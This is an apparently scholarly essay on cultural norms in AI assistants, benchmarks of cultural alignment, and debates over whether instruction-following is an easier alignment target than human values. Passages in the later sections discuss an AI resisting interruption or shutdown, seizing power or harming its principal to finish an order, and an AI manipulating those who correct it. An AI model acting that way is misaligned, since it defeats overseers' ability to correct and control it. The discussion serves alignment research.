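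Correct guesses have a cost too. Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for short stories and found that stories by the same model resembled each other more when the prompt named a country. The rise was small, from 0.337 to 0.368 on a similarity scale for one Gemma model and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Another model also judged these stories more stereotyped. The researchers got better results by changing the model's internal state directly. They took the average state for prompts with a cultural cue, subtracted the average for matching prompts without one, and added the difference, v, while the model was writing:

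new state = old state + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the change. The stories became local but stayed varied. This is promising, although someone still has to decide which culture to steer towards for each user.

Naming a country does not always prevent offence either. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' replies with and without the country in the prompt. When the country was named, Gemini 2 Flash's violations of norms about how people treat each other fell from 22 to 16 per cent, GPT-4o's stayed at 15 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 4 to 7 per cent. Language models judged the replies, and people had not yet checked their verdicts, so the small differences may mean nothing. The paper also separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. An assistant that knows a country's etiquette can still make the mistake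 of applying norms between people to itself. For example, someone who would never interrupt an elder may not mind an assistant that interrupts, and may expect it to be more deferential than any human.

People within one country also disagree more than a list of national norms suggests. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, Britain, India, South Africa and the United States about situations where a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India might want to start while the food is hot, although people usually wait for the host. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed with one another least about situations in their own country.

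Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in groups they belong to. Outsiders may also agree with each other because they know only the general rule. Either way, a developer who asks foreigners about a culture, or trains a model mostly on what foreigners have written about it, will probably get a picture that is too uniform. The models in the study did not capture people's disagreement well either. Across questions, the correlation between variation in the best model's answers and disagreement among people was only 0.24.

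### What tests of cultural alignment measure

Most of these tests treat each country as a single culture, compare a reply with a documented norm and report a percentage. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tried to capture differences within countries, using 3,766 scenarios about ethnic, religious and regional groups. Ten models explained their judgements, and another model scored how far each explanation relied on the particular group's norms. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 out of 1.

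Vo and Koyejo conclude that yes-or-no tests overstate how well models understand culture. The weak explanations support this, but their other results are more mixed. Across four sets of questions, asking models to explain themselves raised their score from 0.67 to 0.74, on a measure that gives equal weight to each type of answer. Multiple-choice questions also overstate models' understanding in *The Culture Within*. Given only the country, the three models picked the right option 76 to 87 per cent of the time but gave matching advice in their own words 58 to 75 per cent.

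Some critics object to the percentages themselves. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that developers who use nationality, race or religion as a stand-in for culture never decide what a culturally aligned reply should be, so a reply counts as good if it resembles the benchmark's list of facts. They think a particular exchange between a user and a model can be culturally aligned, but a model can't be culturally aligned in general. They recommend that researchers observe how people use these systems and ask users from different groups what they thought of the replies.

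Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, questions whether anyone can infer people's values from their behaviour. Her example is the Balinese cockfight, as the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described it. Men bet much of a year's income at even odds on a visibly outmatched bird. An observer who took the bets as evidence of what these men want would conclude that they are bad at gambling. According to Geertz, they are betting to show loyalty and save face, and the money is secondary.

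The same behaviour fits very different motives, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker hand. Behaviour is still useful evidence, since Geertz learned what the bets meant partly by watching people. But he also talked to them, and he had more context than a data set of bets would contain. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that one to three years of fieldwork is impractical for AI developers, and no assistant could do it for each user. For a single request, a few sentences from the person concerned may be the best substitute.

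The criticism applies directly to CCBENCH. Two of its Afghan norms are that a person may leave medical decisions to a husband or father, and may agree to a treatment plan out of politeness without intending to follow it. A reply scores higher if it takes account of these norms when the person follows them, but the right way to do so is far from obvious. A good doctor who suspected polite agreement would try tactfully to find out what the patient intended. A doctor who invited the husband to decide might be respecting the patient's wishes or helping someone override them, and nobody could tell which from a checklist based on a country's profile.

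### Dissenters, divided communities and harmful norms

A person who rejects a norm still lives among people who enforce it. For example, a man whose family expects to discuss every medical decision together might tell his assistant, "Book me a vasectomy consultation on Thursday." An assistant that puts the family norm first might suggest that he talk to his parents, which he has plainly decided not to do. One that ignores the norm might add the appointment to the calendar he shares with them. The assistant has to know the norm and recognize that he is departing from it so that it can keep the appointment private.

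Current models may give uneven help to people whose preferences conflict with local norms. Borah and colleagues had six mostly small models choose between a local norm and a person's preference. The models allowed the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and favoured the norm in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. They were also strictest with people from the country in question and more lenient with foreigners. A Pakistani in Pakistan who dislikes a local custom would then get less support than a visitor who shares that dislike, though the Pakistani has probably thought about the custom far more. One model, a small version of Mistral, nearly always favoured the norm, even when everyone involved preferred to ignore it.

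CASA builds a similar assumption into its scoring, because an agent passes only if it points out the broken norm. The friend in China, however, might collect clocks. A brief warning would do no harm, but a second one would imply that the user doesn't know their friend.

A divided community may have no single norm to follow or reject. Suppose the secretary of a migrants' association is organising a memorial dinner and tells an AI assistant, "Do the seating the usual way." Older members seat men and women at separate tables, while younger families sit together. An assistant that looked up the customs of the members' home country would probably find the older practice and present it as what everyone does. The seating plans from the association's last few dinners would be much better evidence. If those vary too, the secretary has to choose, and the assistant can help most by explaining whom each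 plan would upset. A plan with some tables of each kind might avoid the choice.

Neither a local norm nor the principal's wishes can justify harm to a third party. Several of the Chinese norms in CCBENCH concern a family's reputation, and one allows a person to hide a serious diagnosis from the wider community. Suppose someone who follows this norm has tuberculosis and asks an assistant to write to friends from last week's dinner, giving a harmless excuse for missing the next one. The request is clear, and an assistant that considered only the norm would write the excuse. But the friends may have caught the disease, and nearly anyone, in any culture, would want to know. An assistant that ignored the norm might press the patient to tell everyone. It could instead suggest letting a clinic contact the friends without naming the patient, which would protect both the friends' health and the family's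 reputation.

Cases like this are easier than many because hardly anyone disputes that untreated tuberculosis is harmful. People do disagree about whether letting a father choose his daughter's doctor harms her. An assistant that enforces its own answer to such a question as a universal limit may only be applying its cultural default. The safest limits are therefore few and concern injuries that people nearly everywhere recognise. On other matters, Zhang and colleagues recommend presenting norms as expectations of limited scope, which users can contest or decline to follow.

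### Asking, inferring and setting limits

Asking is the most direct way to avoid both the default and the stereotype, but it takes more effort from some users than others. A user from an unfamiliar culture may have to explain something every day, while one who shares the assistant's default rarely has to explain anything. Questions can also fail for cultural reasons. One Burmese norm in CCBENCH is to give the answer that seems most likely to please, including a "yes" that only means the person is listening. A user following this norm might say yes to "Shall I include your family in this?" while wanting the opposite. An open question, such as "Who should receive the results?", would probably work better.

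AI models don't often ask users for missing information. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 91 invented prompts in which goals conflicted, the people affected disagreed or important information was missing. Only 13.7 per cent of the replies fully dealt with the difficulty, for instance by asking for the missing information or setting out the opposing positions. Counting partial successes raised the figure to 27.2 per cent. The study was a small pilot. It suggests, plausibly, that training on human ratings discourages asking, because people who rate single replies tend to prefer a fluent answer over a question.

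When a model correctly infers a user's culture, the user doesn't have to explain it. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, 2026) lists cues a model could use, including a stated place, the language of the request, the name of a local dish, earlier conversation and the user's IP address. These cues can conflict, as when someone with an American IP address writes "flat" for an apartment. The researchers recommend that a model estimate how reliable its guess is and, if it has no good cues, acknowledge the ambiguity rather than default to Western norms.

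What someone has said about their own habits is much better evidence about them than their name or address, which indicate at most what people like them often do. The possible harm from a mistake also matters. An assistant can safely guess which dish a user means by a local word, because the user will notice a wrong recipe. It should be more cautious about assuming that a patient wants her husband consulted, because he may already know about her condition by the time she objects.

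An assistant often doesn't need to ask or guess. It could give the women in Kabul and Leeds the ordinary schedule and add that anyone who is fasting should check with a pharmacist about moving the doses. That sentence assumes nothing about either woman, takes the one in Leeds a second to read, and gives the one in Kabul a way to keep both her treatment and her fast.

Developers' written rules for their models combine all of these approaches. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider both the immediate request and the unstated standards a reply should meet, and to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, help people on their own terms and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. The constitution also sets a strong default of respecting basic values that most humans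 share, such as opposition to torture and exploitation, and forbids a short list of actions whatever the user says.

In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to look beyond the literal wording of an instruction to its intent and context, and to make reasonable assumptions about what users and others involved would want. When a request is unclear, a model should generally try to help, but it should ask first if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

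Both companies thus largely let the model decide which assumptions are reasonable for a particular user, and the CCBENCH results suggest that models often judge this poorly when a person only hints at their norms. Users could make the task easier by describing their habits once, in their own words, and correcting the description when it is wrong. An assistant would learn more from "I fast in Ramadan, and my parents don't need to know about my appointments" than from the name of a country.

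## What the answer implies for how hard intent alignment is

Even an assistant that knows its user's habits can fail the user. A woman whose father has just died tells an AI assistant, "Have Dad's flat cleared by Friday." The assistant might not know that Jewish families traditionally bury old prayer books instead of throwing them away. It might know this but still put the books in a skip because its training rewarded it for meeting deadlines. Or it might misjudge a box of letters, which would matter far more if the box were in landfill than in storage.

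Builders therefore have to deal with an assistant's knowledge, its motives, and the harm its mistakes cause. On Christiano's de dicto reading, intent alignment covers only the motives, so an assistant that throws out the prayer books in good faith is aligned despite its ignorance. The family will be just as upset as if it were misaligned, though, and people who ask how hard it is to build an AI that does what a person wants usually have all three difficulties in mind.

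### Following instructions as an easier target

In 2024 the AI researcher Seth Herd argued that a very capable AI that follows instructions would be easier to build than one that pursues human values. An instruction-following AI would have one basic goal, to do what its principal tells it, as the principal means it. Herd calls this "do what I mean and check" and compares it to the conduct of a good employee, who may know a great deal about what the boss wants from life but acts only on what the boss has asked for. An employee who is sure that the boss needs a holiday still doesn't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking. If the boss wants a European division, the employee comes back with several plans, because each would rule out different options later.

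This simplifies what the AI has to want, because nobody needs to settle what humanity should want for the rest of time before switching it on. It also makes mistakes easier to correct. The principal can tell the AI to stop, to describe its plans, and to say honestly what it is trying to do. If its goals are slightly wrong, its answers can help people fix it. As a comment in the forum discussion *Model integrity MAI on value alignment* points out, a new instruction can correct a misreading of an old one, whereas an agent with the wrong values will keep pursuing them.

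An AI that follows instructions still has to know nearly as much as one that acts on human values. Herd estimated that the language models of the time understood what people meant more than 90 per cent of the time, and hoped that reviews before major actions would catch many of the remaining errors. His plan also relies on AI improving slowly, over months or years, so that people can find problems while it is still too weak to do much harm. An AI that took instruction-following to an extreme might seize power so that it could carry out any future order, or kill its principal so that nobody could interrupt the order it already had. Herd thought that pausing AI development would probably be wiser than building either kind of AI.

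In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd wrote that instruction-following now seemed harder to him than he first believed, but still probably easier than giving an AI human values. He was also surer than before that developers would try it. One problem is that training rewards a model for carrying out its latest instruction. A capable AI with that goal has a reason to resist interruption, because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off or gives it another one. Herd suggests giving the AI ranked standing orders to shut down on command first, stay open to new instructions second, and carry out the task third, though he admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. Another problem is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A model that can reason about these conflicting aims and remember its conclusions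 may end up with goals that nobody chose.

Herd also worries about the principals, because obedience is dangerous when the person giving orders is foolish or malicious, and the danger grows as more people control powerful AIs. One reader replied that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it only a reflex. As AI becomes more capable, the reader argued, people will find many more ways to ask for something that hurts others, and the AI will need to understand human values to weigh those consequences. Herd agreed that developers might end up mixing the two aims.

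The AI also has to know whose orders count when someone impersonates the principal, the principal dies, or several people share authority. Of Herd's four problems, this one depends most on the background of a request. If the woman's brother tells the assistant to keep the piano, some families would expect the eldest child to decide, and others would expect the decision to fall to the person paying for the clearance. An assistant that only followed instructions would still need a local norm to determine whose instructions to follow.

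### Whether "do what I mean" brings values back in

Several people who discussed Herd's proposal think it contains the problem he hoped to avoid. According to one, people want an AI that does what the principal's values imply the principal meant, and an AI that understood those values perfectly and acted on them would in effect have them.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) develops the objection by arguing that every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so an AI must either settle the ambiguity itself or ask. If it asks, the answer will be ambiguous too, so at some point it has to stop asking and act. It needs to know a lot about people's values to stop at the right point, to guess how they would trade one instruction against another, and to tell when they would regret getting what they asked for. It also needs a motive to use that knowledge. The post concludes that an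 AI aligned with its developers' intent would have to carry out something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but for those developers alone, and that anything less would eventually break down.

The woman's assistant could easily get into this regress. It asks what she wants to keep, and she says, "Anything sentimental." It asks what counts as sentimental, and she says, "You know, photos and things." When it asks a third question, she gets frustrated and wishes she had hired a person.

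Another participant replied that a person's values don't determine a single correct reading. Someone who keeps failing to quit smoking might be making a mistake whenever they light up, or might really want to smoke and be trying to quit to please other people. In the same discussion, someone imagined an AI that responds to a request for coffee by reorganising the principal's life so that they sleep better and stop wanting coffee. That might serve the principal's values very well on some reading, but it doesn't follow the instruction. So an AI has options between obeying someone and taking charge of their life.

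Herd accepted that reading an instruction perfectly would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values, but said that following instructions tolerates errors much better, because the principal can explain as much as they like and the AI can ask as often as it needs to. He also said he meant only people's short-term intentions, since they have few definite intentions about the distant future.

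Tolerance of error does resolve the regress, because an assistant can stop asking once any remaining mistakes would do little harm, even if it hasn't removed every ambiguity. The woman's assistant could avoid having to find out what "sentimental" means by sending her pictures of the furniture to approve and putting every book, paper and photograph in storage for her to go through when she is ready.

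Whether a mistake can be undone is mostly a physical question, so an assistant can answer it even when it doesn't know what people value. A critic could object that judging which mistakes do little harm still takes values, since a tin of old buttons looks worthless to anyone who doesn't know whose they were. But the assistant can work out whether someone could get the tin back without knowing who would miss it. This works less well for the very powerful AI that Armstrong had in mind, which could not avoid having effects that nobody can undo.

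*Intent alignment seems incoherent* also raises the question of what an AI should do if a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which it receives instructions. If the AI obeys, it ignores what its developers want, but to refuse, it needs another way of telling what they want, which they may not understand. Limiting the goal to short-term intent doesn't remove this difficulty. Human employees face a mild version of it when they get a forged email from the boss, and a careful employee calls the boss before sending any money. Checking like this is a good habit for an AI assistant too, provided it can still reach the person whose instructions it needs to confirm.

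### Pointing at what a model already knows

Older arguments about alignment mostly assumed that builders would have to write human values down. In a series of forum posts and replies in 2026, several people argued that this is no longer true. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) dates the change to about 2022. Before then, nobody could define a word like "happiness" in terms a computer would apply correctly, but a language model learns how people use the word from its training text. In one example, a child asks a model how to find the farm where the family dog has gone to live, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. Answering well takes some understanding of grief and of a particular story some parents tell when a pet dies.

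Roger Dearnaley makes a stronger claim in *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026). Dearnaley accepts Yudkowsky's view that a safe AI has to understand at least one entire human morality, but thinks that models trained on tens of trillions of words and word fragments already understand many, from different cultures. On this view, developers need only a short description that picks out the right part of this knowledge. In Anthropic's early experiments, an instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible worked surprisingly well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's models a fuller description, which Dearnaley puts at 22,000 words.

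Dearnaley also estimates that a human morality comes to roughly a gigabyte of data, and that the part specific to one culture would fit in about a thousand books. A thousand books of plain text take up nearly a gigabyte, so on this very rough estimate a large part of what the AI must know is local.

A model can know what people want without acting on it. *Alignment is proven tractable* describes OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, in which researchers trained language models on examples of people following instructions well. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had learned to be useful to people, even though the larger one presumably knew far more about them. Training can also shift a model's aims in ways nobody intended. When researchers trained models only to write insecure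 code, the models began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, although they had presumably forgotten little about human values.

These results fit Yudkowsky's claim in a 2024 note that the complexity of human values matters for what an AI must want. According to *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful AI at any target at all. If that is right, the choice between shared values, local norms and normative competence affects only the smaller part of the problem.

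In *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), Zack Davis agrees that models' grasp of human values is good news, but doubts that pointing an AI at those values would still work if it searched hard for the best possible outcome. A model's idea of "good" may match people's on familiar cases but differ on strange ones, which such a search will tend to find. In the discussion below the post, Davis gives the example of an assistant trained never to write erotica. A superintelligent version might conclude that human sexuality is itself immoral and alter everyone to remove it. Davis allows that people's own preferences might guide such a search no better, in which case the problem may be searching that hard.

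Some evidence suggests that a model's aims can carry over to unfamiliar situations. In 2026 Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. When the company then tested the model on dilemmas it faced itself while using software tools, the model's rate of misconduct fell to zero. This is encouraging because the training conversations included no such situations. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that looks for outcomes nobody has imagined.

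People may also disagree about which outcomes a description allows. One reader of Dearnaley's post suggested that an AI could obey the principles in it by making everyone immortal but sterile, then raising genetically modified children who were easier to please. Dearnaley replied that the principles plainly ruled this out. The reader then described a gentler plan. Dearnaley summed it up as people choosing, with an AI's help, to engineer themselves for better emotional intelligence, and thought it might be acceptable. Both were thoughtful readers, and no existing custom could have settled the question for them.

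Davis would therefore emphasize training AIs to accept correction, which may be a simpler aim than human values. Any alien that built an AI would want to be able to correct it, whereas friendship and sweets matter to humans in particular. A commenter objected that such an AI must not manipulate the people who correct it, and that working out what counts as manipulation is about as hard as making the AI moral. Davis replied that current systems can follow a rule against interfering fairly easily, because doing nothing satisfies it. The objection is stronger across cultures, because an assistant that repeats a suggestion three times after its principal has declined might be showing ordinary courtesy in one country and wearing the principal down in another.

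Herd, who also joined this discussion, thought following instructions was probably at least somewhat easier than having the right values, but he was not sure and knew of no real attempt to compare the two.

### What a shared starting point is worth

Davis also sets out, without accepting it, an argument for trusting a model's values over any one person's. If the correct morality were a list of 100 yes-or-no answers, and each person had a one-in-ten chance of getting each answer wrong, only about one person in 38,000 would get them all right. But different people make different mistakes, so a model that learned from everyone and went with the majority would get nearly everything right. The argument works if the differences between people are random errors. If a whole culture gives a different answer because its customs are different, following the majority discards information that an assistant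 there needs.

A simple statistical model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose an assistant has to advise a guest how late to arrive for dinner, and measures lateness in quarters of an hour. It starts from the average for all humanity. Cultures depart from that average by different amounts, and T is the variance of these departures, the average of their squares. The assistant can also watch dinners in the guest's own culture. Guests there don't all arrive at the same time, so each observation is a noisy guide to what the culture expects, and S is the variance of the noise. If the assistant combines the human average with n observations as well as possible, then

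expected squared error = TS / (nT + S)

Suppose S is 4. Some things hardly vary between cultures, and how long hungry guests will cheerfully wait for food once seated may be one of them. If T is 0.25 for such things, the assistant's expected squared error is 0.25 before it has watched any dinners. Arrival times vary more, so T might be 1. The error then starts at 1, and the assistant has to watch 12 dinners to reduce it to 0.25, because (1 × 4) / (12 × 1 + 4) = 0.25.

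In this model, normative competence also reduces the number of dinners an assistant needs. An assistant that noticed which late arrivals made the hostess purse her lips, for instance, would learn more from each dinner, with less noise. If this lowered S from 4 to 1, it would need three dinners instead of 12.

These figures are averages over all cultures, and the assistant does worse in an unusual one. Its estimate is a weighted average of the human average it assumed and what it has seen, with weight nT / (nT + S) on what it has seen. After four dinners with T = 1 and S = 4, that weight is one half. If guests in this culture arrive half an hour later than the assumed average, which is 2 units, the estimate will be off by 1 unit on average, and a guest who follows the advice will tend to arrive a quarter of an hour early.

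The table gives the expected squared error when T = 1 and S = 4.

| Dinners observed | Average over all cultures | Culture at the assumed average | Culture 2 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The assistant needs 20 dinners in the unusual culture to reach an error of 0.25, while its error in a culture at the assumed average never rises above that. From the third dinner on, guests in the unusual culture would be better off if the assistant ignored the human average and relied only on what it had observed, but it has no way to determine this in advance.

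Real assistants may have a worse starting point than this one, because they learn from text, and some cultures have published far more text than others. The models that Arif and colleagues tested, for example, leaned towards English-speaking countries by default. A better starting point can help as much as more observations. An assistant that knew the guest's religious community could start from that community's average.

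The formula also treats errors of the same size alike, even when their consequences differ. Arriving early causes a moment's embarrassment, and the next invitation gives the assistant another observation. But a dead man's flat is cleared only once, so the assistant doesn't get 12 attempts to learn from.

### Whether each answer makes the task easier

If interpreting one person requires knowing all the values that humans share, intent alignment is no easier than alignment with human values in general, because the AI has to know the same things in either case. It might not have to live by those values to interpret people, but Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI that nobody can interrupt would also have to want what people value.

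Language models have arguably already acquired most of this knowledge, so builders have largely done that part of the work. They still have to give the AI the right aim, but an aim that the principal can correct is probably easier to get right than one that has to be right from the start. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that clears flats, but less so for a system that searches for outcomes nobody has described, because the AI's concepts may no longer match the human ones it learned from when applied to such outcomes.

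If local norms are enough, intent alignment is easier, but only for routine requests that the norms cover and where people can correct mistakes. The AI needs to know less, since the customs of house clearance in one town, for example, are a small part of human morality. It also only has to get the job done without doing anything the community would object to. And its mistakes resemble those of human workers, for which communities already have remedies such as apologies and refunds.

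This restriction matters little only if the AI can recognise which requests aren't routine. Someone who favours local norms could argue that nearly everything people ask for is routine and that an AI can hand the rest back to its principal. But an assistant with the wrong cultural default would see nothing unusual about a shelf of old prayer books, and would put them in the skip without asking. A rule of asking when in doubt therefore gives the least protection to people whose norms the assistant doesn't know well.

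Normative competence does the most to make intent alignment easier. Builders would have to supply one ability instead of every community's norms, and the communities that have been written about least would gain the most. The assistant could keep up with changing norms and learn when people expect it to ask. It would need an additional motive to respect the norms even when nobody was watching. The NormGym results suggest that current models have normative competence only in part.

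Disapproval comes after the deed, so a community can teach an assistant this way only if it survives the assistant's mistakes and can still make its disapproval felt. A powerful enough AI might leave it unable to do either. An assistant can learn a great deal from other people's mistakes, as newcomers do, and doesn't have to destroy anyone's letters to find out that people mind. But a far more capable AI could make mistakes that nobody has made yet, and it couldn't learn about those by watching others. For decisions that risk such mistakes, the ability to learn norms makes intent alignment no easier. The AI would have to rely on what it already understood about people's values, and people would need to be able to stop it.
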